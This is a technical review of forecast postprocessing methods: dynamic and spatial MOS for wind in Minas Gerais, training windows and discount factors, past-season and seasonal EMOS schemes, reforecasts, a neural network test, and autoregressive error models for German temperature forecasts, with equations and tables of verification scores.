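Most of this follows from the equations. The errors are correlated between stations but independent from one hour to the next. The correlation could directly improve tomorrow afternoon's forecast at one station only if tomorrow afternoon's error at a neighbouring station were already known. It isn't, so the best guess for the error is zero everywhere. Spatial correlation can improve the point forecast only indirectly, through slightly better estimates of the coefficients. The stations are also far apart. Minas Gerais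 covers nearly 600,000 km², about 10,000 km² per station, so most neighbours are near or beyond the limit of the correlation's estimated range.

The spatial models can also estimate wind between stations by kriging, a form of interpolation that weights observations according to their spatial correlation. The team used DGOP to map the forecast and its margin of error for the whole state. The forecast wind field was smoother than Eta's and generally less windy. The central forecast on these maps comes almost entirely from the regression on elevation, roughness and the other predictors, so DMOS could produce a similar one. The published errors are averages over stations and do not show how accurate the maps are between them.

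Spatial correlation matters more for totals. Suppose the forecast errors at two wind farms 20 km apart each have a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and the correlation between them is 0.37. The error in the average of the two forecasts then has a standard deviation of 0.83 m/s. A model that ignores the correlation would give 0.71 m/s and make the interval for the average too narrow. A grid operator would care about this difference, but scores calculated station by station cannot show it.

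### Simulated wind fields

The team also tested the six models on artificial data, for which they knew the true process. Static MOS generated the wind speeds in the first scenario, DGOP in the second and STEMOS in the third. The training period was again 10 days.

| | Fixed coefficients: MAE | Interval score | DGOP: MAE | Interval score | STEMOS: MAE | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
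| Ensemble mean | 3.41 | – | 3.41 | – | 3.06 | – |
| MOS | 0.75 | 3.1 | 2.94 | 8.9 | 3.18 | 9.8 |
| GOP | 0.75 | 3.2 | 2.84 | 8.9 | 3.02 | 9.7 |
| SEMOS | 0.75 | 3.2 | 2.78 | 8.7 | 3.01 | 8.9 |
| DMOS | 0.75 | 3.1 | 1.63 | 9.5 | 1.62 | 6.8 |
| DGOP | 0.75 | 3.2 | 1.59 | 9.1 | 1.56 | 6.2 |
| STEMOS | 0.75 | 3.2 | 1.55 | 5.4 | 1.59 | 9.4 |

When the true coefficients were fixed, the dynamic models performed almost as well as static MOS, with mean absolute errors within 0.3% of its errors and interval scores within 2%. This is reassuring for a forecaster who does not know whether the bias is changing. The result also agrees with the theory, because 59 stations supply enough observations to estimate eight coefficients well even with a memory of 100 hours.

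When the simulated coefficients changed, the dynamic models roughly halved the error of static MOS. In the STEMOS scenario, static MOS was worse than the uncorrected ensemble mean because it corrected for an average of past biases that no longer applied. The gain on real data was only 12%, so the real coefficients probably changed much less, relative to the noise, than the simulated ones.

In the DGOP scenario, DMOS and DGOP had worse interval scores than all three static models, although their point forecasts were far better. DGOP scored 9.1 on data from its own equations, while STEMOS scored 5.4. In the STEMOS scenario, DGOP scored better than STEMOS. On average, the true distribution gets the best interval score, so the model that generated the data should rank at or near the top. These reversals suggest that the scores depend heavily on chance or on unstable fits.

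### Whether the window has gone

Gomes and colleagues consider it unnecessary to optimise the training window, because their dynamic models automatically give less weight to old observations. This is partly true, since a window that is too long does little harm to the estimated coefficients. With a discount of 0.99, the latest 240 hours carry 91% of the weight, so adding another month of data would hardly change them.

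However, someone still has to choose the discount, which determines the memory. *Bayesian Dynamic Modeling and Monitoring of Network Flows* (2018) calls the discount "a tuning parameter to be chosen". The team chose theirs much as forecasters in 2005 chose a window, by trying several values and comparing the errors. They tried 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 for the first six coefficients, which correspond to memories of 10, 20 and 100 hours. The highest, 0.99, worked best. They tried nothing between 0.99 and 1, so a memory of two or three weeks might have worked even better, but testing one would have required a longer training period.

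A poorly chosen discount factor can make the forecasts much worse. With a discount of 0.90, the mean absolute error of DMOS rose only from 0.93 to 0.95 m/s in these trials, but DGOP's rose from 0.94 to 2.07 m/s and STEMOS's rose to 2.41 m/s. Both spatial models were then worse than the raw forecasts in the main test. Their RMSE was about twice their mean absolute error, which suggests a few very large errors rather than a general decline. A discount of 0.90 gives a memory of ten hours, less than a full day, so the model has to predict the afternoon with coefficients estimated mostly from night-time data.

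The model also still requires a choice of training window, here 10 days. The discounts apply only to the regression coefficients and, in DGOP, to the variance. The transform parameter $\lambda$, the spatial range and the EMOS variance coefficients are constant within the window, and every hour in it counts equally in estimating them. Gomes and colleagues write that a constant $\lambda$ is adequate for 10 days but that a model fitted to a whole year might need one that changes.

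The comparison with static regression used only this one window. Over 240 hours, static MOS weighted all data equally, so their average age was 120 hours. DMOS discounted older data, which reduced the weighted average age to 75 hours. A static regression on the latest six days would have used data of about the same average age as DMOS and made a simple, informative comparison, but the team did not try it.

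The RMSE of static MOS was 13% higher than that of DMOS. A shorter window would probably not have closed this gap, because the random-walk formulas suggest that it should have been very small even with the 240-hour window. If a single bias drifts at the rate for which a discount of 0.99 is best, the ideal window is about 170 hours, and a 240-hour window raises the RMSE by only 0.1% compared with the filter. Even with eight coefficients, the difference should be about 1%.

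The discount trials support the same conclusion. Extending the memory of DMOS from 10 to 100 hours changed its mean absolute error by only 0.02 m/s, so it would be odd if increasing the average age of the data from 75 to 120 hours were enough to raise the error by 0.13 m/s. Something other than the length of the memory probably contributed to the gap, and the static models' interval scores also suggest problems with their fits. The 12% improvement is therefore better read as an upper limit on what dynamic coefficients achieved here.

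Some of the days used to choose the discounts may also have been test days, though this matters little. For tuning, the team drew five days at random from each season of the same two years as the test days, and they do not state that the two sets were separate. Each season has about 182 days in two years, so with independent draws about two of the 20 tuning days would also be test days on average, and the chance of at least one shared day would be about 90%. However, for DMOS the mean absolute error was between 0.93 and 0.95 m/s with every combination tried, so the choice can have improved the final score by only a percent or two.

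### Automatic ways to choose a discount

This kind of insensitivity is common. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler used a discount of 0.99 to predict the thickness of metal strip in a rolling mill, and got similar results with discounts from 0.97 to 0.995, which correspond to memories of 33 to 200 measurements. In the 2005 window experiments, a broad range of window lengths also worked well.

Several methods could replace the manual search. *Product Partition Dynamic Generalized Linear Models* (2021) gives the discount a prior distribution and estimates it from the data. *exdqlm* (2026), a software package for dynamic quantile models, suggests choosing the discount that gives the best CRPS or a similar score. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (2019) adjusts the discount continuously to reduce the expected squared error of the next forecast. This method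 could shorten the memory after a model upgrade and lengthen it again once the bias had settled.

The likelihood is another possible criterion. Laine explains that the Kalman filter produces it as a by-product, by comparing each new observation with its forecast distribution. A forecaster can run the filter once for each candidate discount and keep the one with the highest likelihood. This takes little time if the filter runs alone, but the full simulation takes 38 minutes per fit, so testing ten candidates on each of 20 days would take more than five days on the team's laptop.

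## Recent days or past seasons: four ways to train a regression

The models in Minas Gerais were fitted to only ten days of data. If a station has several years of records, a regression can also use forecasts and observations from the same season in earlier years. Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, tested whether the benefit of using these past seasons outweighs the slower adaptation to changes in the forecast model.

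They corrected 2-metre temperature forecasts from ECMWF's ensemble at 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, with five each in plains, the foreland of the Alps and the mountains. Lead times ran from 12 to 72 hours in 12-hour steps. They fitted a separate regression for every station and lead time.

### The four schemes

All four schemes use a version of EMOS. The forecast is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and

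$$\mu = \beta_0 + \beta_1 m, \qquad \log\sigma = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 s,$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble. The logarithm keeps $\sigma$ positive.

The first scheme is the usual sliding window. Every day the team fitted the four coefficients to the latest 40 days.

The regularised window uses the same 40 days but stops the fit early. A numerical optimiser approaches the best coefficients in repeated steps, and the early steps usually bring most of the improvement. Here the optimiser starts from yesterday's coefficients and takes only one step, so an unusual day in the training data cannot change them much. Scheuerer proposed this method in 2014 for precipitation forecasts.

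"Sliding-window plus" trains on the latest 40 days and, from each earlier year, the 81 days centred on the same calendar date. With four past years, this gives up to 364 training days instead of 40.

The smooth model uses all days of the past four years and lets the coefficients depend on the day of the year, $d$:

$$\mu = \beta_0 + f_0(d) + \left(\beta_1 + f_1(d)\right)m, \qquad \log\sigma = \gamma_0 + g_0(d) + \left(\gamma_1 + g_1(d)\right)s .$$

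With $\beta_1 = 0.85$, for example, $f_1$ values of −0.15 in January and 0.10 in July give slopes of 0.70 and 0.95. The four functions are cyclic splines, smooth curves whose end on 31 December meets their beginning on 1 January. *Bivariate Gaussian models for wind vectors in a distributional regression framework* (Lang, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) compares such a curve to a sum of several sine and cosine waves. If a coefficient does not vary with the season, its curve becomes flat and the model reduces to ordinary EMOS.

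The team fitted the smooth model once for each test period, which took minutes. A single fit with a window scheme took seconds, but a two-year test needed about 730 fits for each station and lead time.

### How far a short memory lags behind the season

Past seasons might help because a mean of recent days lags behind a bias that changes with the season. Suppose the bias follows a sine wave over the year, between −2 and +2 °C, so that it changes by up to 0.034 °C a day. The data in a 30-day mean used to correct tomorrow's forecast are 15.5 days old on average, so when the bias is changing fastest, the mean is off by about 15.5 × 0.034 = 0.53 °C.

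A decaying average with $\alpha = 0.095$ lags the seasonal bias by at most 0.36 °C, because its data are only 10.5 days old on average. A 20-day window has the same average age and the same maximum lag. If the bias peaks in midwinter and midsummer, the lag is largest in spring and autumn.

A shorter memory reduces the lag but follows more of the daily noise. The next table combines the errors from lag and noise, assuming the noise is independent from day to day with a standard deviation of 2.5 °C. The first three columns give root-mean-square errors (RMSE) in the estimated bias over the year, and the last gives the RMSE of the corrected forecast, all in °C.

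| | Seasonal error | Error from noise | Total error in the bias | RMSE of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day window | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 2.57 |
| 40-day window | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 2.58 |
| Decaying average, $\alpha = 0.095$ | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 2.57 |
| 40 days plus four past seasons | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 2.51 |
| Yearly sine curve, four years of data | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.50 |

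Tuning the memory hardly helps. The best window (about 28 days) and the best decaying average ($\alpha$ near 0.07) still have a total error of just under 0.6 °C. A Kalman filter for a random walk settles into a decaying average, so its error has the same lower limit.

A seasonal term removes the lag because it predicts the change. On 1 April, a yearly curve already includes the change expected by 2 April. A DLM can also include such a term, modelled like the daily cycle in the Minas Gerais model but with a period of a year.

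The scheme with past seasons has a small seasonal error. Its 81-day periods are centered on the date, so they cause no lag, but averaging over them flattens the peaks of the seasonal curve by about 8%. The latest 40 days add a little lag.

In this example, training on past seasons reduces the forecast's RMSE by about 3% compared with the 40-day window. The example favours past seasons because it assumes the same bias curve every year. In reality, a late snow cover or a dry spring can make one year's bias quite different from the next.

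### Erratic coefficients

The coefficients at Innsbruck, in an alpine valley, had a clear seasonal cycle. In forecasts for noon the next day, the slope $\beta_1$ was close to 1 in summer and lower in the cold season. Lang and colleagues take this as a sign that the ensemble forecasts the valley's temperature better in summer. A reviewer pointed out that the slope may also correct an ensemble whose forecasts vary too much or too little, so it does not measure skill alone.

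The coefficients from the 40-day window followed this cycle only roughly. They had strong outliers and differed markedly between the two years plotted. The coefficients for the spread were even less stable than those for the mean, which is not surprising with only 40 values at one station. Gneiting and colleagues also used 40 days, but they pooled many stations.

At Hamburg, the ensemble mean needed little correction at any time of year, and the schemes trained on several years of data produced nearly constant coefficients. The coefficients from the 40-day window still fluctuated strongly, without a clear seasonal pattern, so most of that movement was probably noise.

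Large swings in the intercept and slope have little effect on the correction when the forecast is close to the training temperatures, but they matter most when the weather changes. If most training days are close to 15 °C, an intercept of 0 with a slope of 1 gives nearly the same correction there as an intercept of 3 with a slope of 0.8. For a forecast of 5 °C, the two lines differ by 2 °C.

The regularised window had smoother coefficients, but some changed in unrealistic steps or adjusted slowly. A likely reason is that a single step of the optimiser changes the wrong coefficient. Such a step usually goes in the direction that improves the fit fastest. When the training days are all near 15 °C, a change in the slope has 15 times the effect of an equal change in the intercept, so the optimiser changes the slope much more. If the forecasts have become 1 °C too cold at every temperature, a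 step that fully corrects this at 15 °C raises the slope by 0.066 and the intercept by only 0.004. At 5 °C, the same step corrects only a third of the error.

Lang's *Revision of ‘npg-2019-49’* (2019), a reply to the paper's reviewers, also reports results for three steps instead of one. The extra steps brought the coefficients and scores closer to those of the ordinary window, reducing both the losses in the mountains and the gains elsewhere. Subtracting the average temperature from the forecasts before fitting would separate the slope from the intercept and might work better than extra steps, but the reply doesn't include such a test.

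### Gains before and after a change of resolution

On 8 March 2016, ECMWF refined the grid of its ensemble from about 32 to about 16 km, according to its *Detailed model description*. This changed the height of the model's terrain, which could easily change the temperature bias. Lang and colleagues arranged their data around that date.

| Data set | Training data for the smooth model | Test period | Position of the change |
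|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2010 to March 2014 | The next two years | After the test |
| B | March 2012 to March 2016 | The next two years | Between training and test |
| C | March 2014 to March 2018 | The next year | In the middle of the training data |

The training windows moved forward through each test period, so after about 40 days in data set B, the ordinary window contained only forecasts from the new version. The scheme that included past seasons gradually took in new data but kept much of the old data, and the smooth model used only old data throughout.

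Over all stations and data sets, the two schemes that used several years of data improved the CRPS by a median of about 3 to 5% relative to the ordinary 40-day window. The next table summarises the results by terrain.

| | Plain and foreland | Mountains |
|---|---|---|
| A: past seasons and smooth model | Clear gain | Largest gain |
| A: regularised window | Small gain | Loss |
| B: past seasons and smooth model | Gain similar to A | No gain |
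| B: regularised window | Similar to A | Slightly worse than in A |
| C: past seasons and smooth model | Slightly smaller gain than in A | Gain similar to A |
| C: regularised window | Slightly worse than in A | Worse than in B |

More data therefore mattered more than quick adaptation at ten of the 15 stations, even immediately after the upgrade. The mountain stations gained most under stable conditions, probably because their coefficients varied most with the season, but after the upgrade the old data no longer gave them an advantage. The gain returned in data set C, where half the smooth model's training data came from the new version.

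The smooth model and the scheme with past seasons performed about equally well overall. The smooth model's results varied more between stations and lead times after the upgrade, especially in the mountains, because it was not updated. For a forecaster who already runs a sliding window, adding past seasons is easier than switching to the smooth model, since the same software can fit the regression.

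The ranking may also apply to rain. In *Supplement of Remember the past*, Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison for daily precipitation. They used an 80-day window because a short one may contain very few wet days. They applied a power transform to the amounts and used a normal distribution censored at zero, much like the model for calm hours in Minas Gerais. The two schemes with several years of data again gave the largest improvements, and both short windows again had erratic coefficients.

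The 3 to 5% figure may somewhat overstate the value of past seasons. The team deliberately tested typical versions of each scheme without tuning them, so the only short window for temperature had 40 days. With four coefficients and one station, 60 or 80 days might have been better. The forecasts also ignored the uncertainty of the coefficients, which penalises short windows most. But the schemes with more data were not tuned either, and they did well.

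The study also used only fifteen stations, and each group of five contributed just 30 scores per scheme and data set, one for each station and lead time. These scores are not independent, since the same weather affects neighbouring stations and lead times. Lang and colleagues left out significance tests, so the small differences between the smooth model and the scheme with past seasons mean little.

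### When an upgrade makes old data misleading

How quickly each scheme recovers from a model upgrade depends on how much of its training data is new. Suppose an upgrade suddenly shifts the bias by a constant amount and each scheme estimates the bias with a plain average. The table gives the share of the shift that remains uncorrected in next-day forecasts.

| | After 10 days | After 40 days | After a year and 40 days |
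|---|---|---|---|
| 40-day window | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Decaying average, $\alpha = 0.095$ | 37% | 2% | 0% |
| 40 days plus four past seasons | 97% | 89% | 67% |
| Smooth model, fitted once | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The regularised window isn't in the table because how quickly it adapts depends on the optimiser's step. It uses the same data as the ordinary window but starts from yesterday's coefficients, so it can adapt more slowly.

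The scheme with past seasons recovers from an upgrade in stages. During the first 40 days, its recent window fills with new forecasts. Then almost nothing changes for nine months, until forecasts from the first weeks after the upgrade re-enter the training data as part of a past season. The remaining error would last about four years.

Slow recovery matters only if the shift is large enough. In the earlier example with a seasonal bias of ±2 °C, the 40-day window had a total error of 0.63 °C. From the 40th day after an upgrade, the scheme with past seasons still has a smaller error than that unless the shift exceeds about 0.7 °C. For a yearly curve without any updates, the limit is about 0.6 °C. A smaller seasonal swing or less noise would lower both limits.

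The change in terrain height was well below them. Among the 15 stations, Altdorf in Switzerland had the largest change, 47.4 m, which corresponds to about 0.3 °C if temperature falls with height at the usual rate. When Lang plotted the window's coefficients at Altdorf, they moved no more in the 40 days after the upgrade than during the rest of the year, though a shift of this size is hard to see in such noisy estimates.

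It also seems too small to explain why the schemes with more data lost all their advantage in the mountains. Besides changing the height of a point, a finer grid may represent a valley that the old grid smoothed away, which could change how the bias depends on the weather and how well the spread predicts the error. The published scores do not separate these effects.

Lang and colleagues caution that other upgrades or forecast models could give a different result. ECMWF lists ten more versions of its forecasting system between November 2016 and May 2026, about one a year, so most multi-year archives mix several versions. Data set A probably does too, since the team mentioned further changes during the study period in their reply to the reviewers. They expected these changes to affect 2-metre temperature less because they did not alter the grid.

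### Rerunning the past with the new model

Reforecasts, like those Hamill used, provide a long record from the current model, because the forecasting centre reruns past dates with the new version. ECMWF's current reforecasts cover the past 20 years. For medium-range forecasts, ECMWF runs them for start dates four days apart, so the same five weeks of each year together supply roughly 180 training cases.

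In *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts*, Hagedorn, Hamill and Whitaker compared training on an early set of reforecasts with training on a sliding window. They applied EMOS to temperature forecasts at 439 stations in North America from September to November 2005. They trained one version on the latest 30 days and the other on reforecasts from 1982 to 2001. The reforecasts had one start date a week, so the five weeks centred on the forecast date in each year gave up to 100 training cases.

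For ECMWF forecasts, the two did about equally well a few days ahead, but the reforecasts were clearly better at longer lead times. *Using the ECMWF reforecast dataset to calibrate EPS forecasts* (Hagedorn 2008) found the same at 250 European stations, where the 30-day version no longer significantly improved on the raw forecasts at the longest lead times.

The delay in verification partly explains this. For a ten-day forecast, it raises the average age of the data in a 30-day window from 15.5 to 24.5 days. In the seasonal bias example, this increases the largest lag from 0.53 to 0.83 °C.

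A longer lead time also leaves less information in the same 30 days. The random errors are larger, and those on neighbouring days are more alike. Hagedorn and colleagues found that the correlation between errors one day apart rose from about 0.2 at short lead times to 0.5 at long ones. With a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ days are worth only about

$$n' = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent days. Thirty days thus shrink to 20 at short lead times and to 10 at long ones. If the random error has a standard deviation of 5 °C at ten days, the bias estimated from the window has a standard error of 1.6 °C. With 100 independent reforecasts it is 0.5 °C.

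It is less clear why reforecasts helped so little at short lead times, when Lang and colleagues found that past seasons helped up to three days ahead. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest that recent days may resemble current conditions more closely, for example in soil moisture. They also note that the starting states for their ECMWF reforecasts and the 2005 forecasts were produced differently, so the biases may have differed slightly. Reforecasts had a somewhat larger advantage with an older US model that had no such difference. Lang and colleagues used archived operational forecasts and kept the latest 40 days in one of their schemes, which avoids part of this problem.

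Reforecasts take a lot of computing, so the centre has to choose what to leave out. Hagedorn found that reducing the record from 20 to 12 years worsened the corrections at both short and long lead times, while reducing the ensemble from 15 to 5 members mattered mainly at long lead times. It was therefore better to cut members than years.

Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2019) write in *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* that the results of Lang and colleagues may call into question the need for reforecasts, but that reforecasts still help with rare events and with forecasts several weeks ahead. A four-year archive may contain no heat wave like the one being forecast, in which case no training window drawn from that archive will include one.

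They also tested a way to update a regression without any new forecasts. Their regression sets the slope and intercept from the means and standard deviations of past forecasts and observations:

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_{\text{obs}}}{\sigma_{\text{fc}}}, \qquad \alpha = \bar y_{\text{obs}} - \beta\,\bar x_{\text{fc}} .$$

An upgrade leaves the observations unchanged, so it is enough to know how the upgrade changes the mean and standard deviation of the forecasts. Suppose the observations have a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the old forecasts have a mean of 12 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C. The slope is then 0.80 and the intercept is 0.4. If the new version lowers the forecast mean to 11 °C and the standard deviation to 4.5 °C, the slope becomes 0.89 and the intercept becomes 0.2.

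Demaeyer and Vannitsem calculate these changes with response theory. This treats the upgrade as a small change to the model's equations and uses the old model to estimate the upgrade's effect on average forecasts. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, the method worked for lead times of up to four days. An operational upgrade changes many parts of the model at once, often including the grid, so it may be hard to write as one small change to the equations.

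An overlap period in which both versions run, like the one Glahn suggested for MOS equations, is a simpler way to measure the same shift. ECMWF's *Confirmation* (2026) reports that ECMWF supplied test data for several months before its May 2026 upgrade. If a user has forecasts from both versions for the same days, the average difference between them estimates the change in bias. Both versions are forecasting the same weather, so much of the random error cancels. If the daily difference has a standard deviation of 1 °C, 40 independent days give an estimate with a standard error of 0.16 °C. Estimating the shift from forecast errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 °C over the same number of days gives a standard error of 0.40 °C. The user could then subtract the estimated shift from the new forecasts and keep the old coefficients.

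### A neural network trained on 40 days

Neural networks have many more parameters than EMOS, so a short window should suit them even less. The 2026 test by Baran and Mihalina is consistent with this. They corrected ECMWF temperature forecasts up to five days ahead at 122 stations in five European countries. The table compares their fixed network, trained on 2017 data, with one they retrained daily on the latest 40 days. The results are for 2018, without the penalty on wide intervals that was the study's main subject.

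| | CRPS (°C) | RMSE (°C) | Average interval width (°C) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.198 | 2.08 | 4.4 | 69.6% |
| Rolling 40 days | 1.009 | 1.96 | 7.9 | 96.2% |
| Fixed, trained on 2017 | 0.949 | 1.76 | 6.6 | 94.4% |

The rolling network had a 6% higher CRPS and an 11% higher RMSE than the fixed one. Its intervals had almost exactly the nominal coverage of 96.2%, but were 19% wider. The fixed network's forecasts were slightly overconfident, perhaps because it was trained on a single year.

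The networks pooled all stations and lead times, so even 40 days contained almost 100,000 training cases. But most of these cases were not independent, because hundreds of them came from the same few weather situations. A network trained only on a mild October also cannot learn how the forecasts behave in a November frost. A full year of training data contains about nine times as many days as the 40-day period and covers each season once.

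With an archive of only one year, the fixed network could not separate typical seasonal patterns from the particular weather of 2017. It could also distinguish the seasons only partly, because its seasonal predictor is half a sine wave that rises from January to midsummer and falls back by December, so early April and early October have the same value. A full sine and cosine pair would give them different values and might improve the fixed network further.

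The test does not isolate the effect of the training period, because the rolling network was also smaller. Baran and Mihalina made it smaller to avoid overfitting, and this limit on size is itself a disadvantage of the short window. They also averaged ten training runs for the fixed network and five for the rolling one, which probably made a small difference. A fixed network with fewer predictors and a simpler design had a CRPS of 1.020, slightly worse than the rolling network. The choice of predictors and design can therefore matter as much as the choice between 40 days and a year.

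## Seasonal regression with remembered errors at 283 German stations

The smooth seasonal regression of Lang and colleagues describes the usual bias for each day of the year but does not use recent forecast errors. Jobst, Möller and Groß (2024) added these errors to a similar regression in *Time Series based Ensemble Model Output Statistics for Temperature Forecasts Postprocessing* and tested it at 283 stations in Germany.

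### An error that shrinks back to zero

Let $\mu_t$ be the seasonal regression's forecast for day $t$, and let $r_t = y_t - \mu_t$ be the error it leaves. A positive $r_t$ means that the forecast was too cold, so the sign is the opposite of the one used for bias. In an autoregressive model, each error is a fraction of the previous one plus a new random part:

$$r_t = \tau\, r_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, W).$$

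If yesterday's corrected forecast was 2 °C too cold and $\tau$ is 0.3, the model predicts that today's will be 0.6 °C too cold and raises it by that amount. When the errors behave this way, the correction multiplies the RMSE by $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$, a reduction of 4.6% for $\tau = 0.3$.

Together with $y_t = \mu_t + r_t$, this is a state-space model whose state is the error. The random walk in the filter of Galanis and Anadranistakis is the special case $\tau = 1$. With a smaller coefficient, the state returns to its mean. The predicted error $h$ days ahead, and the variance of that prediction, are

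$$\tau^h r_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad W\,\frac{1-\tau^{2h}}{1-\tau^2}.$$

An error of 2 °C therefore leads to corrections of 0.6, 0.18 and 0.05 °C over the next three days, and the variance soon levels off. With a random walk, the correction would stay at 2 °C and the variance would keep growing.

The observation equation has no separate noise term, so each observation determines the state exactly and the gain is 1. In a random-walk filter, a gain of 1 can make a good forecast worse. Here the coefficient $\tau$ protects against this, because if the errors are uncorrelated over time, its estimate will be close to zero and the correction will almost vanish.

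A state that returns to its mean suits errors that come with a particular kind of weather. A layer of fog may make forecasts too warm for three days, until a front clears it. The old Norwegian filter kept lowering its forecasts after a cold spell had ended. An autoregressive correction would also be wrong on the first mild day, but by only a fraction of the previous error, and the correction would be nearly gone a day or two later.

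The same property is a weakness when the bias changes permanently. If a model upgrade makes every forecast 1 °C colder, the correction with $\tau = 0.3$ removes only 0.3 °C of the shift, however long it lasts, whereas a random-walk filter eventually removes all of it.

The model can also use several past errors and let them vary around a mean $\eta$ other than zero:

$$r_t = \eta + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\tau_j\,(r_{t-j} - \eta) + \varepsilon_t .$$

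For two past errors and $\eta = 0$, the state becomes a vector, and the equation takes the form used for the daily cycle in Minas Gerais:

$$\begin{pmatrix} r_t \\ r_{t-1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tau_1 & \tau_2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} r_{t-1} \\ r_{t-2} \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \varepsilon_t \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

### AR-EMOS, the earlier version

Two members of the team had already used autoregressive errors without a seasonal regression. *Probabilistic temperature forecasting based on an ensemble AR modification* (Möller and Gross, 2015) studied one-day ECMWF forecasts at 383 German stations in 2010 and 2011. The errors of the raw ensemble mean were significantly autocorrelated at every station. Part of this autocorrelation may have come from the seasonal cycle of the bias, which also makes the errors of neighbouring days similar.

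Their method, AR-EMOS, fits the equation with several past errors to each ensemble member separately. The member's raw forecast takes the place of $\mu_t$, and $\eta$ is the member's average error. AR-EMOS then adds the predicted error to the member. The mean of the forecast distribution is the average of the corrected members. The team tried fitting windows of 30 to 210 days and chose 90. An automatic criterion sets the number of past errors, $p$. If $p$ is zero, the method only removes the average error of the last 90 days.

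Remembering past errors improved the forecasts only slightly in this first test. AR-EMOS had a CRPS of 1.460 °C, against 1.471 °C for EMOS with a 25-day window. An equal mixture of the two distributions lowered the CRPS much further, to 1.407 °C. The EMOS distributions were too narrow and the AR-EMOS distributions slightly too wide, so mixing them improved the calibration. The AR-EMOS distributions were too wide partly because the method used the variance of the whole error series, although its correction had already removed some of that variance.

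In *Probabilistic Temperature Forecasting with a Heteroscedastic Autoregressive Ensemble Postprocessing model*, Möller and Groß (2019) let the width depend partly on the ensemble spread and extended the method to longer lead times. They tested it at 76 German stations over 12 years. EMOS used a 30-day window, and AR-EMOS used 90 days for the errors plus 30 for the width. The last column gives the number of stations where AR-EMOS was significantly better at the 10% level.

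| Lead time | EMOS, CRPS (°C) | AR-EMOS, CRPS (°C) | Reduction | Stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.906 | 0.903 | 0.3% | 31 |
| 2 days | 1.010 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 64 |
| 3 days | 1.124 | 1.095 | 2.6% | 70 |

The advantage grew with lead time. A remembered error should become less useful at longer lead times, so error memory is unlikely to be the cause. The longer window is a better candidate, because random errors grow with lead time and make a 30-day fit noisier. AR-EMOS also fixes the slope of each member at 1, so it does not have to estimate a slope from a month of data.

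### From a 30-day window to standardised errors

Jobst and colleagues used ECMWF's 50-member ensemble, started at 12 UTC, with lead times of one to five days, so all the forecasts were for early afternoon in Germany. They fitted the new models separately for each station and lead time, using 2015–2019 for training and 2020 for testing. The comparison included six corrections.

EMOS has four coefficients and a 30-day sliding window, and AR-EMOS has sliding windows of 90 and 30 days. These windows kept moving through 2020, while the other four models kept the coefficients estimated from the five training years.

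Seasonal EMOS follows the smooth model of Lang and colleagues, but sine and cosine waves replace the splines. The intercept and slope for the mean, and those for the logarithm of the standard deviation, each vary with the day of the year as

$$f(t) = a_1\sin\frac{2\pi t}{365.25} + a_2\cos\frac{2\pi t}{365.25} + a_3\sin\frac{4\pi t}{365.25} + a_4\cos\frac{4\pi t}{365.25}$$

around a constant. The second pair of waves completes two cycles a year, which allows, for instance, a short winter peak and a long flat summer. The model has 20 coefficients and about 1,826 training days, or 91 days per coefficient. The 30-day window has fewer than eight.

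The next model adds autoregressive errors to seasonal EMOS. Jobst and colleagues first fitted the regression and used its errors to choose how many past errors to include and the starting values. They then adjusted all the coefficients together to minimise the CRPS, whereas AR-EMOS estimates the mean and the width in separate steps.

A further version lets the variance react to recent errors. It multiplies the seasonal variance by a factor $g_t$ that follows a standard model of changing variance known as GARCH:

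$$g_t = \omega_0 + \omega_1 g_{t-1} + \omega_2 \left(\frac{\varepsilon_{t-1}}{\sigma_{t-1}}\right)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_{t-1}$ is the standard deviation from the seasonal regression. With the invented values 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the factor averages 1. An error three times the expected size raises it from 1 to 1.8, which widens the next day's distribution by 34%.

The last version applies the memory to standardised errors. It divides each error by the standard deviation forecast for that day,

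$$z_t = \frac{y_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

predicts the next $z_t$ from the previous ones and multiplies the result by the new day's standard deviation. Suppose yesterday's forecast was 2 °C too cold, today's standard deviation is 1.5 °C and the coefficient is 0.3. If yesterday's standard deviation was 1 °C, the error was a large surprise and today's forecast rises by 0.9 °C. If it was 4 °C, the same error was unremarkable and the forecast rises by only 0.2 °C. The filter of Pelosi and colleagues likewise learns less from errors on days when the ensemble members disagree.

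### How much came from the season and how much from memory

The table gives the averages over all stations and lead times in 2020. The intervals have a nominal coverage of 96.1%.

| | CRPS (°C) | RMSE (°C) | Interval width (°C) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.165 | 2.06 | 4.9 | 74.7% |
| EMOS, 30 days | 1.007 | 1.90 | 6.4 | 90.1% |
| AR-EMOS | 0.943 | 1.79 | 6.4 | 93.4% |
| Seasonal EMOS | 0.908 | 1.75 | 6.7 | 95.3% |
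| With autoregressive errors | 0.902 | 1.73 | 6.5 | 94.7% |
| With changing variance as well | 0.902 | 1.74 | 6.3 | 93.9% |
| With standardised errors | 0.890 | 1.71 | 6.4 | 94.9% |

Moving from the 30-day window of EMOS to the seasonal model reduced the CRPS by 10%, and adding the best form of error memory reduced it by another 2%. The seasonal model therefore accounted for about 85% of the total improvement over EMOS. Seasonal EMOS, which does not use recent errors, also beat AR-EMOS by 4%.

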